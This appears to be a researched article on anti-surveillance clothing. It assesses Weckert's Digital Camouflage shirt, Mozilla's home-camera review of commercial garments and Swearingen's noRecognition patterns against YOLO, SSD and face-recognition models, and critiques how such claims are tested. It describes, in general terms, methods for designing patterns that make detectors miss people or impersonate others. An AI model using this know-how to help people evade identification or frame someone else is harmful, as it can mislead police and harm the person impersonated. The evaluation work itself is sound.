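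In one picture on the project page, the software marks every passer-by except the wearer. Weckert does not give a YOLO version, confidence threshold or success rate there, and labels some of the page's images as AI-generated. The filmed tests of AdvTexture, a different pattern, are a better guide to what a buyer might expect. The AdvTexture T-shirt worked well close to the camera but lost most of its effect at 7 metres and was weaker from the side.

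In the AdvSerial tests, older patterns computed on YOLOv2 had almost no effect on much newer versions of YOLO. Digital Camouflage may therefore need a new design whenever a new version comes into wide use, and people who bought the old shirt would have to replace it.

Weckert acknowledges most of these limits. He says results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting, and that the shirt is neither a way to evade the police nor a promise of anonymity. This is much more careful than Ars Electronica's *Digital Camouflage*, an earlier festival description that called the work "A textile that makes you invisible to AI." Dezeen went further in August 2026, reporting that AI video systems cannot detect the shirt.

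Reuter (2026) writes in *Künstler verwirrt KI-Überwachung mit Hypnose-Shirt* that the shirt's effect on the surveillance system at Kottbusser Tor in Berlin is unknown, and Weckert agrees that no outsider can check.

### Testing shop-bought clothes with a home camera

Most of the evidence on commercial garments comes from their sellers. The Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* is a rare independent test. It covers clothes from Cap_able, AntiAI Clothing, Yelo Pomelo, Oogaly and RiotAssembly, as well as glasses from Reflectacles that block, absorb or reflect infrared light. Prices ranged from $8 for a medical mask to $770 for Cap_able's most expensive garment.

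The reviewer set up an Imou home security camera to send a phone alert whenever it detected a human. She walked past it first without protection and then in each product. The camera sent no alert when she wore any of the four Yelo Pomelo products or any of the AntiAI Clothing garments. The review doesn't give separate results for the other clothing brands.

This result is surprisingly good. In the filmed studies, researchers usually had full access to the detector, and their clothes still failed in some frames. The sellers probably didn't have such access to Imou's software. Perhaps the camera uses a small, weak detector, or any loud pattern is enough to confuse it. Testing an equally colourful but ordinary shirt would help to distinguish between these explanations, but the review includes no such test.

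Phone alerts are also a crude measure of detection, because many home cameras limit how often they send them. A second walk soon after the first may produce no alert, whatever the person is wearing. This limit probably doesn't explain all the results, because the camera did send an alert when the reviewer wore the Reflectacles glasses. But the review doesn't report how many times she repeated each walk, how far she was from the camera or how long she waited between walks. A buyer can't assume that one of these shirts will work on another camera, or even on the same one at night.

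The glasses had the opposite result from the clothes. They didn't prevent the human alert, but they stopped the reviewer's iPhone from recognising her face and a colleague's Windows computer from recognising his. The same distinction between detecting a person and recognising a face explains the dispute between Cap_able and NtechLab.

The reviewer then tried the clothes with a program that estimates body pose from a webcam. She had trained it with Teachable Machine, a Google tool for building simple models. The garments that had evaded the Imou camera didn't fool it.

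That result is relevant to the cameras at Kottbusser Tor. Software that looks for fights or people lying on the ground needs some information about posture. Some pose programs first run a person detector, then search for joints inside each box it draws, so they would miss anyone the detector missed. Others search the whole picture for joints such as elbows and knees, and may find a person YOLO missed. Without knowing which method the Berlin system uses, it is impossible to tell whether success against YOLO would carry over.

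### Protection or protest

The Guardian reported in July 2026 that some designers expect anti-surveillance fashion to become mainstream. According to Yaacov (2026), in *Can fashion beat facial recognition?*, the article cited a poll in which about 60% of British respondents saw facial recognition as another step towards a surveillance society. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, which doesn't currently make anti-surveillance clothes, told the newspaper that one celebrity wearing such a garment to a major event could make it popular.

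The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was more sceptical. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, he worries that the clothes are mostly "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. He argues that there is no reason to trust the clothes without serious testing, and that even a garment that passes a test may stop working when the software changes.

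The weak evidence for commercial garments supports the first part, though the security researcher Bill Swearingen is now testing patterns on software taken from real cameras. The AdvSerial results support the second part, although AdvTexture's partial success against YOLOv8 in simulated walks showed that an update doesn't always defeat a pattern. The greater problem for someone relying on the shirt is that they get no warning when it fails, and may find out only when a guard or police officer stops them.

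Reuter reports a similar criticism, that such techniques work only briefly and give people a false sense of security because companies train their software on the new patterns. During the pandemic, for example, facial recognition systems struggled with masks at first and then improved. That improvement also complicates the advice in 404 Media's January survey that the most effective equipment may be ordinary items already in the reader's closet. Ordinary items that cover the face are better suited to countering facial recognition than a patterned shirt, but they don't guarantee anonymity either.

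Harvey has come to a similar view. In HOLO's *Resistance Can Only Happen at a Collective Level* (2021), he says that so-called adversarial attacks on neural networks mostly make them stronger. Research on defences partly supports this, since retraining on known patches improved several defences. But Zhang and colleagues' outfit still hid its wearer in most filmed frames, whichever of the nine defences they used.

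If the clothes are a form of protest, a technical failure matters less. Didero told Domus that Cap_able's garments are designed "to make a problem visible and to provoke a reaction". She argues that people can refuse cookies on a website but can't refuse cameras in the street. Schneier quotes a commentator named Bell, who said that none of these products are "tried and tested" but that fashion is "a visible sign of resistance" even when it works imperfectly. Vargas (2026) concludes in *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don’t expect an invisibility cloak* that the clothes currently work better as a privacy statement than as reliable protection.

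Nicole Scheller, co-founder of the German label Urban Privacy, says that adversarial fashion can protect people's identity and raise awareness because it is so eye-catching, according to The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend*. Tidball also praises it as both protection and a public statement.

A protest garment should attract attention, but a garment meant to help someone pass unnoticed has to work on guards and bystanders as well as detectors. AdvTexture's designers also wrote the code used for Digital Camouflage. Raters found the AdvTexture shirts very unnatural, which suits a protest but makes them a poor disguise.

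The surveillance scholar Torin Monahan raised a deeper objection in *The Right to Hide? Anti-Surveillance Camouflage and the Aestheticization of Resistance* (2015). He argued that such designs turn resistance into an aesthetic performance, which attracts media attention without necessarily challenging the violence and discrimination that surveillance can involve. They also make avoiding surveillance a matter of individual choice and leave the institutions behind surveillance in place. Better patterns wouldn't answer this objection, because even a perfect version of Cap_able's $770 garment would protect only the people who could afford it.

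Several designers have made statements that bear on this criticism, though not necessarily in reply to it. Harvey largely agrees with it, and now says that resistance can happen only collectively. Rose publishes instructions and links to free software so that people can make their own designs, which means the project depends less on selling clothes. Part of the proceeds from Weckert's shirt goes to organisations that defend digital civil rights and oppose the expansion of surveillance. Buying the shirt therefore helps fund political work, but people who don't already oppose the cameras still have to be persuaded, and there is no good evidence on whether the shirt does this.

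Weckert argues that if a piece of fabric can disable a surveillance system, people should ask how much to trust the system before allowing it into public space. His argument depends partly on the shirt working. His demonstrations show a weakness in YOLO, which he calls a widely used representative of the same technology, but he can't show that the Berlin software shares the weakness, so the police could reply that their system is different.

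His other argument is stronger because it would hold even if the shirt failed. The public can't test the system or find out who made it, and so can't independently check such a reply. Opening the software to outside testing would address that problem but wouldn't satisfy people who object to the cameras even when they work. Reuter argues that their only real defence is a law that bans or drastically restricts the technology.

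Tidball told the Guardian that if anti-surveillance clothing became effective, it could "get political very quickly" and might be banned.

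## noRecognition: patterns tested on software from deployed cameras

Weckert can't test his shirt on the software at Kottbusser Tor, but Bill Swearingen, a security professional in Kansas City, tested his patterns on a person detector from surveillance cameras already in use. In simulated trials, that detector missed the wearer 61.7% of the time. Swearingen presented the project, noRecognition, in August 2026 at Black Hat and DEF CON, two security conferences in Las Vegas. He also raised money for a T-shirt, a hoodie and a neck gaiter printed with his patterns. His public test on a working camera, however, used a patterned car, not a person in the clothes.

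Swearingen spent decades in security, partly on red teams, which attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. In his slides, he calls a camera "just a parser", meaning a program that turns raw input into structured data, according to *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026). He compares adversarial patterns to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for ordinary text, such as a name, and the database runs them.

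In both SQL injection and adversarial patterns, the attacker controls the input. Injected SQL runs as a command, whereas a pattern only shifts the detector's scores, so it may work in one frame and fail in the next. SQL injection also has a standard fix, keeping text and commands separate, and detectors have no equivalent.

### Searching for patterns

TechSpot reports that the project began as a small test lab for defeating open-source detectors one at a time. Some early designs failed, including shirts covered in text and others in dozens of human faces, according to rawveg's summary of an article in Dark Reading. Swearingen then turned to dense geometric patterns.

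Sources describe the search for patterns differently, perhaps because the method changed over the year. Kymberlee Price, a member of Black Hat's review board, wrote in *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year* that the patterns come from a genetic algorithm, which scores a collection of patterns, keeps the best, and combines and randomly alters them to make the next generation. TechSpot describes reinforcement learning, which Swearingen calls teaching the model "how to paint". The model generates a pattern, tests it on detection software and learns from the result.

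*DarkCogswell* (2026), a summary on the amateur radio site hamradio.my, uses another name for the project and lists both methods. It adds a third, which is essentially the KU Leuven loop with the same three loss terms.

Unlike that loop, a genetic algorithm needs only the detector's scores, so it can work with more kinds of software. But each test provides less information, so it needs many more tests.

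Swearingen ran 31.7 million digital tests, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). This figure measures the amount of computation, not how well the patterns hide people. The number of patterns tested was probably smaller. If a "test" means running one model on one picture, trying a single pattern on 240 pictures with eleven models takes 2,640 tests, so 31.7 million tests would cover only about 12,000 patterns.

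### Eleven models with three different tasks

TechSpot reports that the patterns can defeat all eleven detection algorithms Swearingen tested. This sounds like success against eleven person detectors, but hamradio.my lists only five:

| Task | Models | What counts as defeating the model |
|---|---|---|
| Person detection | YOLOv8n, YOLOv5s, two versions of SSD, and a YOLOv5 detector from deployed cameras | It draws no box around the person |
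| Face detection | InsightFace, RetinaFace, and two entries based on a design called MTCNN | It draws no box around the face |
| Face recognition | ArcFace and FaceNet | It fails to match the face or matches it to someone else |

The five person detectors are also fairly similar. Three belong to the YOLO family and two are versions of SSD. None is an R-CNN or transformer detector, and patterns computed on YOLO models have often transferred poorly to those families. Small, fast models are a sensible choice for imitating a cheap camera, but a company that analyses its footage on a server could run a larger model.

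The two face recognisers turn a picture of a face into a list of numbers, 128 of them in FaceNet's case. If the lists for two pictures are close enough, the program treats the pictures as showing the same person. A T-shirt isn't part of the face picture, so its pattern doesn't affect the list. A neck gaiter pulled up over the nose could change the list, whether it's patterned or plain.

One of the project's goals is impersonation, which means making a recogniser match the wearer to another person. If that person is on a police watchlist, the wearer could attract more attention than with a bare face. The other person could also be blamed for what the wearer does.

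Swearingen's Black Hat talk and his later interview on the Shared Security Podcast were both titled "Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?" But the interview's show notes treat person detection and facial recognition as different problems. The distinction matters to buyers because hamradio.my gives no success rates for any of the six face models.

The project may have needed different patterns to defeat all eleven models. If one shirt beats only YOLOv8n and another beats only SSD, the project has defeated both models, but each shirt protects its wearer from only one. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that beating a single model is "a solved problem for me" and that he is still searching for one pattern that works across many. That agrees with the Maryland study and most later work on transfer.

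### One detector from real cameras

News reports often connect the project to particular companies. According to Price, Swearingen tests his patterns on the same architectures that run inside Axon police body cameras and the systems of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, and Palantir, a data analysis company. An architecture is the layout of a neural network, and training sets the weights that determine how the network responds to a picture. Two companies can train the same architecture on different footage and get detectors that react differently to the same shirt.

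On hamradio.my's list, only the last person detector comes from deployed cameras. Rawveg says those cameras were made by Flock Safety, whose number-plate readers operate in thousands of American communities. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding from success against the eleven models that the patterns can fool Axon and Clearview AI devices.

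Flock's license plate readers also detect people, and police have used them at least hundreds of times to search for specific people, according to 404 Media data quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026). One search was for a "person wearing orange vest and construction hat". Such searches could make a conspicuous hoodie a liability, because if the pattern fails in even one frame, police have an unusually good description to search for.

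Using the detector's actual weights is an advance over most of the earlier studies, which relied on public models. Researchers no longer have to guess whether a pattern computed on a public YOLOv5 also works on the version in the camera. But the weights don't reproduce the whole camera, and Wei and colleagues' tests showed how much a patch's success can depend on the camera's processing.

### Subtracting the result for a black garment

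The project's scoring rules, as hamradio.my describes them, are stricter than those of many academic studies. The first rule separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering someone up:

$$\Delta = T - B$$

Here $T$ is the share of trials in which the detector misses a person in the patterned garment, and $B$ is the share in which it misses the same person in a plain black garment covering the same area. If the detector misses the patterned garment in 65% of trials and the black one in 10%, the difference attributed to the pattern is 55 percentage points.

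The second rule is to test each pattern on people who did not appear in the pictures used to design it. The third is to report the worst camera angle instead of the average or the best. Take an invented hoodie, tested on new people from four angles:

| Angle | Missed in the pattern | Missed in black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| 45 degrees | 65% | 10% | 55 points |
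| Side | 35% | 15% | 20 points |
| Back | 75% | 10% | 65 points |

An advertisement could truthfully claim an 80% success rate for this hoodie. The average difference is 52.5 points, but under the project's rules the score is 20, which is the most useful figure for someone who can't choose which way to face.

Instead of subtracting the control's success rate, Liang and colleagues discarded every image in which the control already hid the person. For the invented hoodie at 45 degrees, this would leave 90 of every 100 trials. If the pattern hid everyone that the black garment hid, it would succeed in 55 of those 90, or 61%. The same trials can therefore produce a result of 65% without adjusting for the control, 61% after discarding images, or 55 points after subtraction.

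Black is also an imperfect control. At night, a black garment may hide its wearer quite well, which would make the pattern's contribution look too small. Against a pale wall, it gives the wearer a clear outline, which could make the contribution look too large. To test whether any busy print would work as well as the computed one, the project would need a second control with random shapes in similar colours, like the random outfit in the test of cloth and aluminium clothing.

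### The simulated results

Hamradio.my gives success rates for two of the eleven models. In digital trials, patterns covering the whole garment evaded the camera-derived detector in 148 of 240 trials, or 61.7%, and evaded YOLOv5s in 90%. The figures are second-hand, and hamradio.my doesn't give the confidence threshold for either.

Neither figure fully follows the project's scoring rules. The trials did use new people, but the summary reports no result for the black garment, so the pattern's contribution is unknown. The pattern would have added about 52 percentage points if the camera's detector missed 10% of people in black, or about 32 if it is a weak detector that missed 30%. The 61.7% also appears to combine all the trials, so the result from one angle could be much worse.

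If the 240 trials were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. It is probably larger, because several trials may have used the same person or nearly the same view.

A search this large can also make a pattern look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 patterns all have a true success rate of 52%, and the computer tests each one on 240 pictures. About two thirds would score between 49% and 55%, but the highest scorer would probably reach about 62% by luck. Testing on new people doesn't prevent this if the computer also uses them to choose the winner. The winning pattern needs another test on people who played no part in the choice. Hamradio.my reports that the program ranks patterns by their advantage over black, but not whether the 240 trials came before or after the final choice.

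Both detectors are versions of YOLOv5, but the success rate was 28 percentage points lower on the one from real cameras. The patterns or thresholds may have differed, but a company's own training could easily have this effect. If so, a test on a public model can greatly overstate how well a shirt works against the actual product, even when the architecture is the same.

There is much less evidence for printed clothes. In a preview, Price promised that Swearingen would end the Black Hat talk with a printed pattern, a camera and "ten models failing in real time". A live demonstration can show that a print works under one set of conditions, but it doesn't measure how often the print works. Hamradio.my gives no success rate for printed fabric.

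Xu and colleagues' T-shirt lost 17 percentage points between digital tests and real clothes, and Zhou and colleagues' walking outfit lost 8.5. A similar loss would leave noRecognition at roughly 45% to 53% on the camera-derived detector, before subtracting the control.

### A Toyota Yaris and a live Flock camera

The project's first public test took place at DEF CON on 7 August. Swearingen and Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a live Flock camera. The camera recorded the car, but its detection software logged nothing, according to Bitdefender.

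This test used the complete camera, including the lens and image processing that the simulated trials lacked. It was only one test, as Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car* (2026) points out. Donut Media had not yet released the video when Carscoops published its report. Neither Carscoops nor TechSpot explains how the team checked what the software had logged or includes a response from Flock.

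The reports also don't mention a test in which an unwrapped Yaris drove past the same camera. Roadside cameras make mistakes with ordinary cars too. According to Jalopnik, the town of Roseville, California, reported that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. Misreading a plate is a different error from failing to detect a car, but both are reasons to measure how the camera performs without the wrap.

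If the camera failed to log 20% of ordinary cars, a wrap with no effect would have a one in five chance of passing a single test. Its chance of passing five tests in a row would be about 1 in 3,000. Alternating between a wrapped and an unwrapped car would take an afternoon and make the result far more convincing.

Success with the car would reveal little about the hoodie. Car panels are large and rigid, so the pattern keeps its shape, while a hoodie wrinkles as the wearer moves. The software also has to miss a person instead of a car. Swearingen said that the wheels were a challenge, presumably because the wrap doesn't cover them and they are a strong sign of a car. A person in a patterned hoodie has a similar problem because the pattern doesn't cover their bare head or their trousers.

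### What the backers paid for

The Kickstarter campaign had a goal of $5,000. It passed $40,000 in August, and the Shared Security Podcast put the total at more than $130,000 by the end of the month. On 4 September, a day before the campaign was due to close, it had reached $194,103 from 1,138 backers, according to rawveg. Backers pledged about $171 each on average.

Fast Company Middle East described a run of 50 of each item, with every pattern made for a single person. With more than 1,100 backers, Swearingen must have either expanded the runs or sold many people something else. A success rate for one pattern also doesn't automatically apply to another, so each garment would need its own test.

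The simulated garments may have covered more of the body than the products do. That could matter a great deal, since UV-Attack's texture lost most of its effect when it covered only the upper body. A T-shirt and gaiter leave the legs and most of the arms without the pattern. A hoodie covers the arms but not the legs.

Most of the patterns are repeating tiles, like AdvTexture. Fast Company Middle East reports that a pattern's exact size is critical to whether it works. If so, distance should matter too, because a pattern appears half as large in the image when the wearer is twice as far away. Swearingen told TechCrunch that he wants the patterns to be large and clear enough to work at a distance, but the published figures don't include a range.

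Opinions differ on how the clothes look. Price writes that they don't look unusual to someone nearby. Carscoops compares the wrap on the Yaris to a 1990s jet-ski brochure, and Fast Company Middle East reports that Swearingen puts function before appearance. Without ratings like those Hu and colleagues collected for AdvCaT, there is little reason to expect the clothes to pass as ordinary fashion.

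Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera companies can't train their software on them. This may protect a pattern until someone wears it outdoors. After that, the operator of any camera that films the wearer can add the image to the detector's training data. Giving every buyer a different pattern should slow this down, because the operator would have to learn what many patterns have in common. But some defences, such as adversarial training on faint noise, don't need examples of the clothes.

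Secrecy also prevents other researchers from testing the best patterns. Jalopnik found little technical detail in the project's public material and compared Swearingen to a lock-picker who doesn't want to teach the trick. Swearingen could have the patterns tested without publishing them by lending an independent tester a few finished hoodies, along with plain black ones in the same sizes.
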